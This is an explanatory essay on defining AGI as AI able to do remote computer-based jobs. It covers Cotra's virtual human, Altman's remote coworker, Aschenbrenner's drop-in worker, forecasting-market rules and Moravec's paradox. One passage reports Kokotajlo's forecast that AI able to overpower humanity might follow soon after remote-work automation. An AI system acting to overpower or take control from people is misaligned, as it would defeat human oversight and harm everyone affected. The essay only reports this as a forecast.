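# Automation of remote and computer-based work as an AGI milestone

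## What the remote-work milestone is and where the idea came from

The remote-work milestone is the point at which AI can do all, or a stated share, of the jobs that people can do remotely. These are jobs that someone can do entirely from a distance with a computer and an internet connection, such as most bookkeeping and programming, but not nursing or roofing. Many forecasters and some AI company leaders use the milestone as a working definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work rather than in one speciality such as chess. They usually call an AI that would meet the milestone a "drop-in remote worker", meaning one that a firm could take on like a new remote employee, without rebuilding the workplace around it.

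Forecasters want a marker like this because people use the word AGI to mean different things. If one person expects AGI in 2028 and another in 2045, they may disagree about the technology, or they may just have different systems in mind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, attributes much of the apparent disagreement about dates to definitions. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but *Pathways to AGI* (2026) points out that definitions of this kind leave open which human is meant (the best at the task, an average one, or one picked at random) and whether the AI must match that person or do better. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since said of AGI that "we never defined that" and proposed, as Windows Central reported, that everyone agree it "kinda went whooshing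 by". Nobody can check a statement like that, but an outsider can at least investigate whether an employer can give a job to an AI and get the work back at an acceptable price.

A task is one work activity, such as matching an invoice to a payment. A job is the set of tasks one person holds, and an occupation is a class of similar jobs, such as bookkeeper. People often confuse these terms. When commenters on the blog Astral Codex Ten debated a bet about AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, one asked whether the bet counted every individual job or only every type of job, and what it meant to "replace" a worker.

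An agent is an AI model that takes a series of actions with tools to reach a goal, whereas a plain chatbot only answers. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a working loop. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 solved about 2% of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software-engineering tasks, but between 14% and 23% inside the scaffold of Devin, an early programming agent. What AI can do at work therefore depends on both the model and the scaffold.

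### Cotra's "virtual human"

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, a senior research analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, was trying to estimate when AI would transform the economy. Cotra defined "transformative AI" by its effect, as software that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. In an interview that May, the podcast host Daniel Filan raised the worry that this definition gives no idea of what the program would look like or do.

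Cotra agreed that it was not concrete, and used a more definite idea for the modelling. This was the "virtual human", a system that could do the range of work a person can do remotely, at roughly the same quality, cost and speed. Because the definition included cost from the start, an AI that did an accountant's work perfectly for ten times an accountant's salary would not have met it.

Cotra used the virtual human as a step in estimating how much computation it would take to train a transformative model. She treated the human brain as a computer, with a central estimate of about 10^15 operations per second. Because human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones (cameras compared with eyes, for instance), she guessed that a transformative model built in 2020 would have to be about ten times larger than the brain estimate. Cotra considered a virtual human "sufficient if not quite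 necessary" for the economic transformation. The real system might be superhuman at some things, have gaps elsewhere, and be somewhat less capable than a person overall. Later writers mostly kept the virtual human but dropped this qualification. It matters to forecasters who use the milestone as a stand-in for economic upheaval, because on Cotra's account the upheaval could come first.

### Altman's remote coworker

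Altman's version is looser and better known. Altman compared AGI to "a median human that you could hire as a coworker", able to do "anything that you'd be happy with a remote coworker doing", including learning to be a doctor or a very competent programmer.

IBTimes UK's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Under Fire*, following Business Insider, attributes the remark to a 2022 episode of Lex Fridman's podcast. The page for episode 419, Fridman's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, labels that conversation as Altman's second on the show, and the first came out in March 2023, so the 2022 attribution can't be right. A far more likely source is the conversation that Reid Hoffman published as *AI for the Next Era*, which he and Altman recorded at a summit of the venture capital firm Greylock in August 2022. The chapter list for Greylock's video includes a segment called "Define AGI" that starts at 27:19 and lasts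 a little over a minute. Since the year and subject both fit, citations of the line should point to that interview.

The "median human" comparison drew complaints when a magazine profile revived it in September 2023. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute called it "a bit offensive", according to IBTimes UK. The commentator Daniel Miessler made a more useful complaint in *OpenAI's Purpose is to Build AGI, and What That Means*. He doubted that a person of median IQ would make a solid programmer, attorney or scientist, and thought a competent coworker in such jobs would need an IQ nearer 120. He then argued that the coworker's level of intelligence matters less than its generality, meaning that you can hire this coworker to learn anything.

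Altman seems to have meant that the AI could learn a job, rather than that it could already do it, since "learning how to go be a doctor" is about what the coworker could become. This makes the definition hard to test. A median human can't practise medicine without training, so an AI that botches a job on its first attempt might still qualify if it could learn to do it. A test based only on finished work would miss such an AI. Altman's wording also doesn't mention price, whereas Cotra's did.

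### Aschenbrenner's drop-in remote worker

Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, popularised the phrase in a long essay series published in June 2024. The first part extrapolates AI progress from more computing power, more efficient algorithms and what he calls "unhobbling", which means fixing the obvious ways in which a model's set-up stops it from using abilities it already has. His evidence for unhobbling includes results from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. On METR's agent tasks, the GPT-4 base model scored 5%, the version that OpenAI released scored 20%, and later versions built on the same base model, with better training, tools and scaffolding, reached nearly 40%.

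Aschenbrenner thought that AI in 2024 already had the raw intelligence to do a decent part of many people's jobs, but that it lacked three things.

The first gap is onboarding. GPT-4 resembled a smart new hire who arrived five minutes ago and hasn't read the company's documents or message history, talked to the team or looked at the code. Such a person is not much use yet but would be quite useful after a month. Aschenbrenner suggested that developers might close the gap by giving models very long contexts (the text a model can take in at one time). Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could already take in more than a million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Two years later, the gap apparently remained. The AI Corner's newsletter *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman finally talked. 10 things matter* quotes Altman in 2026 describing a model that knows all of a user's context as no longer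 that far away. An executive's comment about a coming product is weak evidence, but it suggests that the onboarding gap was harder to close than the others.

The next ingredient is the ability to think for a long time. Most useful mental work takes hours, days or months, but the models of 2024 answered almost immediately. Aschenbrenner quantified the gap by assuming that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute and works 40 hours a week. The right-hand column below has a worked example for each of his rows.

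| Tokens a model can use coherently | Human equivalent, per Aschenbrenner | Worked example at 100 tokens a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | A few minutes | 300 tokens = 3 minutes |
| Thousands | Half an hour | 3,000 tokens = 30 minutes |
| Tens of thousands | Half a workday | 24,000 tokens = 4 hours |
| Hundreds of thousands | A workweek | 240,000 tokens = 40 hours |
| Millions | Multiple months | 2 million tokens = about 8 working weeks |

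He placed the then-current ChatGPT in the top row. Long contexts had not fixed this, because they mostly helped models read long texts, and models that had to write at length eventually went off course or got stuck. He attributed this to a shortage of examples, since hardly anyone posts the complete inner monologue of a month-long project on the internet. He guessed that a modest amount of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) might teach a model to notice its errors, make plans and search among solutions. The conversion in the table measures only the amount of thinking. A model that repeats one mistake for two million tokens has not done two months' work, so the argument depends on models also learning to correct their errors.

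The last ingredient is the ability to use a computer, which Aschenbrenner thought was the most straightforward. He compared ChatGPT to a person in a sealed box whom you could text. He expected that models that handled images and sound as well as text would soon be able to join video calls, send emails, read shared documents and operate ordinary office software.

Together, these would produce what Aschenbrenner called "something that looks a lot like a drop-in remote worker". A company would onboard it like a human hire. It would message colleagues on Slack, use the company's software, submit code for review, and be able to spend the equivalent of weeks finishing a big project by itself. He expected firms to find it much easier to adopt than the less capable models that would come before it. A few pages later, he equated this capability with AGI. He argued that by 2027, AI systems would be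 able to take over "basically all cognitive jobs", by which he meant every job that people could do remotely.

The description and the equation are different claims, although people often quote them as if they were the same. The description is about one agent doing well at one company, and its details (pull requests, dev tools) come from software engineering, while the equation covers every remote job in every occupation. Aschenbrenner gives a third standard on the same page. He complains that people have been defining AGI downwards and says he means a system that could fully automate his own job or his friends' jobs, the work of an AI researcher or engineer. An AI could meet that standard and still do poorly at other remote jobs, such as claims adjusting.

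The differences between these bars don't matter much for Aschenbrenner's argument. AI researchers can do their work entirely on computers, so AI that could only work remotely could still speed up AI research, and the improved systems would then handle the remaining work, including robotics. He could therefore set his milestone at remote work. A forecaster who doubts this feedback loop can't rely on that reasoning and has to say which bar they mean.

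### How the phrase spread

Forecasting sites took up the idea within months. On Manifold, where people bet play money on the answers to questions, someone posted *Will we develop Leopold's 'drop-in remote AI workers' by end of 2027?*, and by December 2024 traders put the chance at 61%. Under the question's rules, something that "roughly equates" to the essay's description would count, even if a company used it only in-house, as long as the public knew about it. If Aschenbrenner said that it had or hadn't happened, his statement would settle the question.

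That last rule bothered one commenter, who noted that Aschenbrenner had a modest incentive to confirm his own prediction and asked the "yes" holders what they would do if somebody else were judging. One replied that their estimate would fall from about 60% to perhaps 50%, which is a large drop, though it's only one trader's off-the-cuff answer. Commenters on Manifold also noticed the gap between the description and the equation. One asked whether traders considered the drop-in worker and the automation of nearly all remote jobs to be the same prediction or thought the second was stronger. Another asked whether the question referred to a general-purpose worker or a software engineer, which they thought would be much easier. Another said in passing that the concept was really Cotra's. That is about right in substance, since the virtual human of 2021 already includes the remote worker, along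 with the cost condition that Aschenbrenner's description omits.

A separate Manifold question, about the exact year in which AGI arrives, further shows why people were switching. Its author had watched AI do things that once seemed to need general intelligence (playing grandmaster chess, explaining jokes, solving problems from a hard mathematics benchmark) and wanted a definition that wouldn't let the question resolve "yes" on a technicality. The author also wanted to allow for AGI arriving without drastically changing the world, which rules out defining it by its economic effects. The drop-in remote worker seemed to balance these aims. The author also brought cost back into the definition. An AI that is both slower and more expensive than a person doesn't count, and it must "commonly make sense" to use the AI instead of hiring somebody.

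One trader in the discussion under Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* was not persuaded and defended a long, hostile Turing test, in which expert judges question a hidden AI and hidden humans and try to tell them apart. The trader thought that hours of questioning by an AI expert, with science PhDs as the human comparison, were not very different from asking whether the AI could hold a remote job. The comparison has some merit, but a few hours of conversation can't show whether a system stays coherent over a three-week project. The creator of the exact-year question made the same point about AIs that lose coherence after a couple of hours.

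The same framing then appears in forecasts, definitions of AGI and statements by AI companies. Adam Khoja, in *AI and Its Consequences*, included drop-in remote workers by the end of 2027 in a list of forecasts and quoted Aschenbrenner's description to show what was at stake. METR's short briefing *AGI* uses the term for AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, even projects that take months. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which argues against building AGI at all, tells readers who work mostly by computer or phone that full AGI could do their job at least as well as they do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* includes a definition that sets the bar at domain experts and explains this as the capacity to automate almost all remote cognitive work. Altman wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year,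 as Fortune (2025) reported, and Anthropic has used a remote-only researcher as a threshold in its safety policy.

### Amodei's geniuses and Mechanize's ordinary workers

Two later versions start from the remote worker and go in opposite directions.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, dislikes the term AGI and prefers "powerful AI". His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes powerful AI as having all the interfaces of "a human working virtually": text, audio, video, mouse and keyboard control, and internet access. It takes on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and does them as a smart employee would, asking for clarification when necessary. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.

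This much matches Aschenbrenner's worker, but Amodei requires far more skill. He wants a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and better than the most capable humans at everything it does through those interfaces, running in millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and he repeated the definition in a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. An AI could meet Altman's or Cotra's standard and still fall far short of this one. A forecast of "powerful AI" is therefore not a forecast of the remote-work milestone, even though the two descriptions share most of their features, and anyone who pools such forecasts is averaging dates for different events.

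The founders of the start-up Mechanize, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), bet in *Mechanize, Inc.* that most of the value of AI will come from automating ordinary labour rather than from "geniuses in a data center". They announced that they would build simulated workplaces where AI agents could practise. Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud* (2025) describes these as imitations of an office desktop and names software engineering as the first occupation to automate.

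The founders' account of what a job involves usefully supplements Aschenbrenner's ingredients. Like him, Barnett and colleagues list using a computer and carrying out long tasks, but they add that the tasks often lack clear criteria for success. They also include coordinating with other people and changing priorities when something gets in the way. Their first complaint about the models of April 2025 is unreliability, which has no heading of its own in Aschenbrenner's scheme, followed by weak handling of long contexts, weak agency and plans that failed. Unreliability probably deserved its own heading, because a person who did brilliant work four days in five but invented figures on the fifth would not keep the job.

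Barnett and colleagues also estimate the potential market from total wages, which are about $18 trillion a year in the United States and about $60 trillion worldwide. These sums cover all workers, including lorry drivers and cooks, because Mechanize's stated aim is "the full automation of the economy". They are therefore far higher than the value of the remote-work milestone. Some of the public reacted badly to the announcement, as Dyos (2025) reported in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*.

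### What the framing replaced

For decades, people have defined human-level AI by the paid work it could do. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects older definitions, including one from 2005 by the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, who wrote that real human-level AI would imply that machines could do "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay". Mark Gubrud's 1997 definition, which METR quotes, required systems usable in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Cotra, and then Altman and Aschenbrenner, added the restriction to work that a person could do remotely.

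The same collection includes John Searle's "strong AI", the claim that a suitably programmed computer "really is a mind", with understanding and other cognitive states. Forecasters could not agree on an experiment that would settle that claim. The collection also includes the coffee test, in which a machine must walk into an average American home, find the ingredients and make a cup of coffee. This test is concrete, but it mostly measures robotics. Forecasting questions tended to combine several tests. According to a commenter on Manifold, the older question on the site Metaculus required a single system to pass a long adversarial Turing test, assemble a model car from instructions written for humans, and reach set scores on an examination benchmark called MMLU and a programming benchmark called APPS.

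The exam part of the Metaculus definition required an average of 90% on MMLU. Aschenbrenner reported that leading models were scoring around 90% only about three years after researchers built the test, which they had hoped would last. Those models had come close to meeting a definition based on exam scores, but they could not do anyone's job from start to finish. This did a good deal to make people look for a definition based on whether a system could be hired to do a job.

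Remote work is also a useful milestone because employers already pay for it, so there is a wage to compare the AI with, and managers know what acceptable work looks like. Using it as the milestone spares forecasters an argument about consciousness. Cotra told Filan that Open Philanthropy had defined transformative AI by its impact partly because people would ask "what if it doesn't have feelings?" or "what if it can't love?" A definition based on work avoids those questions too, because employers can check the work without answering them.

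The definition still leaves questions open. The creator of the exact-year question on Manifold chose the drop-in remote worker as the best definition available, but told traders in capital letters not to trade yet and to ask clarifying questions first. In the comments, the creator was still wondering what fraction of the remote workforce the AI should have to match, and whether to compare it with the cheapest and least skilled remote workers or with a median college graduate in a rich country.

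## How to word the definition so that it can be judged

In October 2025, at least six months after traders began suggesting rules, Manifold's *In what specific year will we hit AGI?* still carried its creator's warning that the definition was a work in progress. People had traded on it anyway. To avoid this, whoever writes a definition has to settle seven things before anyone forecasts, bets or signs a contract on it:

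1. which jobs count, and what share of them AI must be able to do
2. the date from which the list of jobs comes
3. whose work the AI has to match
4. how much it may cost and how long it may take
5. how much set-up and supervision it may have
6. whether AI only has to be able to do the work, or employers have to be using it
7. who decides

### All the jobs, or most of them

If the definition requires AI to automate "all remote jobs", a single job can block the milestone indefinitely. In the United States, a notary who works over video has to be a person with a state commission, so AI could do every other remote job and still miss the milestone. Manifold's *Will AI automate all remote jobs* leaves out jobs that legally require a human, such as those of lawyers and doctors. But it still resolves "no" if people remain involved in any other remote job, however obscure. The exemption also ties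 the bar to legislation. If lawmakers reserved tax preparation for licensed humans, the list of jobs would shrink and the milestone would get easier, with no change in the AI. The exact-year question has a better fix. It judges only the work and ignores any legal, ethical or public-relations reasons for preferring a person.

Most forecasters state a share of jobs or workers instead. In *AI Timelines* (2023), Habryka, Cotra and colleagues asked when AI would be able to replace 99% of "current fully remote jobs". The three forecasters' median answers ranged from 4 to 40 years. They were all answering the same question, so most of that gap must come from disagreement about the technology. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, uses a threshold of 90% of knowledge-work jobs. A commenter on an AI forum had used 50% of remote workers, but thought even 10% would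 change a lot.

AI could automate 10% of remote jobs years before it automates 90%, because the last jobs will probably be the hardest to automate. A government planning for unemployment should use the 10% threshold. Someone asking whether AI has become as general as a person should use 90% or more.

The writer also has to say what the percentage is a percentage of. Suppose an economy has 100 remote workers: 60 support agents earning $40,000 a year each, 30 accountants earning $80,000 and 10 lawyers earning $200,000. An AI that can do only the support work would meet a 50% threshold if the definition counts workers (60%), but not if it counts occupations (33%) or wages (35%).

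### Jobs that change while the AI improves

The same forum discussion pointed out that any share, however carefully defined, depends on which year's jobs it counts. An AI agent of late 2025 could have done many of the jobs that clients posted on the freelance site Upwork in 2022. But by late 2025 most clients would try a chatbot before posting, so those jobs had disappeared from the site, leaving the ones a chatbot couldn't do. If the milestone refers to the jobs people hold on the day of judging, AI could improve for years without getting closer to it.

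Writers can prevent this by fixing the list of jobs as of a particular date, as the word "current" did in the 99% question. ParrotRobot (2025), in *ParrotRobot's Shortform*, objected to such definitions with the example of farming. More than half of England's workers once worked in agriculture and far fewer do now, but it would be odd to say that farm machines perform most economically valuable work. ParrotRobot would count only AI that could still do more than half of the valuable work after the economy had adjusted to it.

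Another user replied that someone in 1800 who asked what share of the 2025 economy goes to mechanised farming would hear a tiny number, as they would for top hats, and would conclude that neither invention would matter. ParrotRobot answered that 50 years of ordinary software progress might automate half of today's tasks without anyone feeling that AGI had arrived.

That answer is fair, but a forecaster can deal with it by adding a deadline. The frozen list is still better for a definition that somebody has to judge, because the judge can collect job descriptions, work samples and wages now. The wages matter because by 2040 some of these jobs may have no human workers left whose pay can be compared with the AI's price.

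### Whose work, and at what price

Cotra's virtual human had to work at roughly the same quality as a person. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026, she used a far higher bar, "top-human-expert-dominating AI", a term she credits to the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. It means AI that is better than any human expert at the tasks people can do remotely from a computer. Such an AI would beat the best virologists at remote virology and the best software engineers at software. This definition makes clear which human to compare the AI with. But employers almost never hire the best person in the world, so AI could take over most remote jobs well before it met this standard.

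Strict wording only helps if people take it literally. Cotra described a panel of about ten people whose moderator asked whether AI would be able to do "everything humans can do" by 2030. About seven said yes. Eight then said that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. When Cotra pressed some of them, they switched to a much milder meaning and said we more or less had AGI already.

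The creator of the exact-year question tried to set a standard for quality and price together. Under a draft from April 2025, the AI qualifies once an employer could do better only by paying a fortune for a rare superstar or by saving money on someone barely literate. This is close to how employers choose, but it is hard to check whether the AI covers "almost all" of the range between those extremes. According to an automatic summary posted on the same page a week later, the definition would instead follow a Google DeepMind paper, with a level of "competent", "expert" or "virtuoso" still to be picked. The creator had told traders to ignore the automatic summaries, but the page still showed two standards.

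The creator's cost rule, that using the AI must "commonly make sense", sets no price. Some forecasters have set one, for example by requiring AI that runs on hardware costing $10 an hour and is more useful than a remote hire for any relevant task. But high demand makes computing more expensive, which could push a capable AI over the limit. Leaving cost out is worse, because cost affects whether employers would use the AI at all. In the comments under *AI Timelines*, one estimate put the running cost of the first human-level AI at about $200 an hour, and a reply lowered it to about $15. Many employers would replace a bookkeeper at $15 an hour, but few would at $200.

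Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, uses time as his scale for AGI. He calls a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* for each task. A one-minute AGI must beat them at tasks such as answering questions about a short text, a one-hour AGI at most tasks in white-collar jobs, and a one-month AGI at supervising large projects. Ngo chose experts because most laypeople have too little experience of any given task for the comparison to mean much. He did not take into account how much computing the AI uses.

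This is a good way to describe partial progress, but it is hard to turn into a statement about jobs. An accountant who spends an hour on a query may also rely on two years of knowing the client, which an outside expert with an hour wouldn't have. A one-hour AGI might therefore do worse than the accountant at a one-hour task.

### How much help the AI may have

"Drop-in" suggests that the AI needs very little help, but new employees get help too. The forum commenter's definition allows a lot of setup, and the AI doesn't have to build its own scaffold, provided that it then works with about as much oversight and context as a human contractor would get. A trader on Manifold's question about Aschenbrenner's worker was stricter. The trader expected companies to write files describing each role, with many example situations, and to employ people to correct those files whenever the AI made a mistake.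 The trader didn't consider that drop-in and bet against it.

Both could describe the same system. A definition should therefore set separate limits for set-up, which happens once, and supervision, which continues as long as the AI does the job. One participant in the exact-year discussion asked Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 for criteria, and it produced a decent supervision rule: a 90% success rate with no more supervision than an average person in the role needs. The criteria also required only three kinds of work, such as customer support and data analysis, which is far too few for a claim about remote work in general.

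Another commenter on Manifold complained that "drop-in remote worker" leaves out the ability to learn from experience. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (Ng, 2026) proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" that covers it. The subject, either an AI or a skilled professional, works at a computer with internet access, a browser and Zoom. A judge designs several days of work without revealing it beforehand. For instance, the judge might train the subject as a call-centre operator, then have it take calls while giving it feedback. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

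Keeping the job secret stops developers from tuning a model to it, as they can with a published benchmark. Ng would be glad to see every current system fail, since he thinks that would reduce hype. He doesn't say how many jobs the judge should try. One is not enough, because an AI that can do 60% of remote jobs has a 60% chance of passing on a job picked at random, but only about an 8% chance of passing on five in a row.

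### Able to do the work, or seen doing it

The rules of the "all remote jobs" question on Manifold require that AI has fully automated the jobs, that the systems are on sale and deployed at scale, and that nobody needs human workers. A commenter asked whether all of these had to be true, and what would happen if AI could do the jobs but some companies couldn't yet afford to switch.

Alexander dates AGI from when AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He calls the time from then until AI actually does half of them the "diffusion gap", and thinks it could easily last several years. Forecasters worried about AI risk have a particular reason to define AGI by ability. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the three forecasters in *AI Timelines*, guessed that AI able to do nearly all remote tasks would come first, and AI able to overpower humanity soon after, possibly in the same month. He expected the actual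 replacement of workers to come last, so a definition based on employment would be met too late to serve as a warning.

Employment is easier to observe than ability, though, and somebody has to pay for a test of ability. The creator of the exact-year question settled on a standard between the two. An AI that could qualify in principle doesn't count until somebody packages it into something that meets the criteria.

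### Who decides

For years, the definition of AGI mattered commercially to OpenAI and Microsoft because their contract ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026) traces the clause's history in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. A 2023 agreement reportedly defined AGI as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would verify any claim by the company to have achieved AGI. In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that its payments to Microsoft would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison interprets as the end of the clause.

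Auditors can check whether a company has reached a profit target, but profit depends on sales and prices as well as on what the AI can do. OpenAI might earn $100 billion from advertisements next to a chatbot, or earn much less from AI that could do any remote job if competitors kept prices down. A panel can examine the AI's work directly, but its members still need a definition to apply.

On Manifold, the person who writes a question usually decides how it resolves. The exact-year question's creator also bets on it and has promised to hand the decision to someone else if it comes down to judgement, but one trader pulled out anyway. Manifold's *In what year will Remote Labor Index automation rate reaches 80%?* avoids this problem by relying on the published leaderboard of a benchmark made of freelance projects. Because leaderboards change, *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score* lets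 a comparable successor version take over. It also excludes AI systems with unfair advantages over the human comparison group.

Without a rule like that, a question can fail when the outside event it relies on fails. The Loebner Prize was a contest based on the Turing test, and Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) resolved as "ambiguous". A much more popular Metaculus question, about the first "weakly general" AI, was still open in June 2026. Its rules require, among other things, that an AI pass a Turing test of the type that would win that medal and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play. The question might stay open even if AI were doing half the world's office work, because nobody had tested it on the game.

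A rule that looks sensible can also introduce a technicality. An earlier version of the exact-year question on Manifold required the AI to pass a long Turing test. A trader pointed out that an honest AI would fail, because it would admit to being an AI when a judge asked. The creator first suggested having the human participants pretend to be AIs, then dropped the requirement.

### One system under five definitions

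After a month of set-up, a hypothetical AI can do 60% of remote jobs (by headcount) as well as a typical skilled employee, at a tenth of the wage and with only ordinary supervision.

| | Exact-year question, Manifold | Forum commenter | Turing-AGI Test, Ng | Ngo's t-AGI | Cotra on 80,000 Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coverage** | Almost the whole range of remote hires | 50% of remote workers, or 10% | Whatever job the judge picks | Most cognitive tasks | Remote tasks in all domains |
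| **Standard** | Better value than all but extreme hires | Does the worker's job | Skilled human | Most experts, given time *t* | Better than any expert |
| **Cost** | Must commonly make sense | No limit | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| **Help allowed** | Not settled | Much set-up, then a contractor's oversight | Several days of training and work, with feedback | Not stated | Not stated |
| **Ability or use** | Employers' preference | Ability | Ability, shown in a test | Ability | Ability |
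| **Who decides** | The creator, or someone the creator appoints | Nobody named | The judge | Nobody named | Nobody named |
| **Imagined AI** | Probably fails | Passes at either share | Fails if set-up must fit into the test | Depends on *t* and on beating experts | Fails |

It would also fail Alexander's 90% bar and the 99% bar in *AI Timelines*.

The month of set-up matters little unless the contract is short and few people hold the job. Say a job pays $5,000 a month, the AI costs $500 a month, and a specialist takes a month to set it up for $10,000 while a human carries on with the work. Over a year, the employer pays $20,500 with the AI instead of $60,000. On a two-month contract, the AI costs $15,500 instead of $10,000, so the employer should hire the person. The AI becomes cheaper early in the fourth month. If ten people hold the same job and one set-up serves them all, the AI is cheaper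 even on the two-month contract.

A wording that settles all seven points might be:

> AI meets the milestone when systems on general sale can do at least 45 of 50 jobs drawn at random, weighted by headcount, from the jobs that people in the United States did fully remotely in January 2026. In each job, the AI must match the median person who held it, for one month, for no more than that person's total pay. Staff may spend up to 40 hours on set-up and then give no more supervision than a new hire gets. Managers from each field, chosen in advance, judge the work without knowing who did it. Licensing laws don't count against the AI.

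The imagined system would probably manage about 30 of the 50 jobs, even if the judges overlooked its month of set-up. A result near the pass mark would be less clear, since 45 out of 50 fits a true share from about 79% to 96%. A larger sample would narrow that range, but each extra job would take the AI another month and use more of a manager's time. Hiding the worker's identity would also be difficult in jobs with many video calls, which may be why Ng's test subject has no webcam.

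## Whether to leave physical work out

An AI could do every remote job in the United States without being able to change a tyre. Forecasters who use the milestone usually accept this because they expect physical work to be much harder to automate, and they don't want slow progress in robotics to hide fast progress in everything else.

### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the classic statement of this expectation in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that it was "comparatively easy to make computers exhibit adult level performance on intelligence tests" or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. People now call this Moravec's paradox. The usual example is chess, where a computer can easily choose a move that beats a grandmaster, but building a robot that picks up the piece is harder.

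Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has tested the claim. A real test would mean rating a sample of all tasks by how hard each one is for people and for machines. Narayanan thinks the paradox looks true only because researchers ignore two kinds of task. They find tasks that are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe, too dull, and they make no progress on tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices.

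Suppose, for example, that out of 100 tasks, 25 are easy for both people and machines, 25 are hard for both, 25 are easy only for people, and 25 are easy only for machines. Across all 100, a task's difficulty for people is uncorrelated with its difficulty for machines. But if researchers drop the 50 tasks that are easy for both or hard for both, the two are perfectly negatively correlated in the remaining 50.

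Another critic reaches a similar conclusion in *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic*, arguing that how hard a task is for people is only weakly related, rather than inversely related, to how hard it is for computers.

This is a convincing objection to a general law, since a toddler's ability to do a task is not enough reason to infer that the task will be hard for AI.

A definition of the remote-work milestone needs only the narrower claim that, among the jobs employers now pay people to do, those that need dexterity will take longer to automate than those done at a screen. This claim could be true even if the general law is false, but it needs its own explanation.

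### Evolution

Moravec's explanation was that evolution has had about a billion years to refine perception and movement. He wrote that "we are all prodigious olympians in perceptual and motor areas", while abstract thought is "a new trick, perhaps less than 100 thousand years old". On this view, reasoning seems difficult only because people are bad at it.

In *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024), Erdil, who later co-founded Mechanize, accepts part of this. Erdil points out that the human genome is hundreds of megabytes, while storing one byte for each of the brain's about 100 trillion synapses would take 100 terabytes. Evolution therefore could only have shaped the brain's structure and the way it learns, and can't have encoded motor skills directly in the genes.

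Erdil puts the brain's speed within a factor of ten of Cotra's figure, which comes to 10^23 to 10^25 operations over the first 30 years of life. Leading AI models already use more computation than that, and far more data. If people still do better at some tasks, their brains must have better learning methods for those tasks. He expects this for skills that are both old and very valuable for survival. Basic communication is old too, but a good communicator gains little when everyone else is bad at it. Computers also exchange information much faster than people do.

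Erdil also suggests identifying such skills by how little people differ in them. Natural selection should leave little variation in a skill it has strongly optimized, and this lack of variation is also why the skill looks easy. For example, some mathematicians are ten times as productive as others, but metabolic efficiency doesn't vary that much between people. In December 2024 he predicted that AI would automate mathematics, software engineering, digital art and the remote parts of management relatively early, and the work of mechanics, plumbers and surgeons later.

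The order has held up well for software, but this doesn't show that evolution is the reason, because a shortage of training data would produce the same order. Erdil's argument is also somewhat circular. More time for evolution helps only if a better design exists to be found, and his main evidence for such a design is that AI performs poorly at these tasks. Narayanan objects on different grounds, that reasoning may depend on the older parts of the brain, in which case there is no separate skill of abstract reasoning that a machine could easily learn.

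### Data and practice

Programmers have put decades of their work online. The first version of OpenAI's Codex learned from 54 million public code repositories, according to the robotics group Grid Robotics in *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026). Robots have no similar store of data to learn from. To build DROID, a well-known collection of robot movements, 50 people across three continents spent a year recording about 350 hours, or about seven hours each. Videos of people are easier to collect, but they don't record how hard a hand is gripping.

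Researchers can test this explanation by adding data and keeping everything else the same. Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, did so in September 2026. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure compared two models with the same task-specific training, one of which had first been trained on Index, the company's large dataset of human behaviour. In 30 unfamiliar homes, that model completed 56% of its trials and the other completed 9%. Figure ran the experiment itself, but the comparison isolates the effect of the added data and suggests that missing data explains much of the difficulty.

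The shortage may not last. Index grows by about 35 minutes of recorded human behaviour every second, according to 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. At that rate it adds 350 hours in ten minutes, although an hour of human behaviour probably teaches a robot less than an hour of robot movement does.

Practice is harder to scale in physical work than in coding. A coding model can run its program, see whether the tests pass and try again in thousands of copies at once. When a robot spills rice, someone has to clean it up before the robot can try again. Simulators help where the physics is simple, and a simulated four-legged robot can learn to walk on rough ground in about 20 minutes, but simulators are much worse at cloth and liquids. Some non-physical work has the same problem. Narayanan points out that AI can't write a million legal arguments and find out immediately which ones are good.

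### Bodies, time and mistakes

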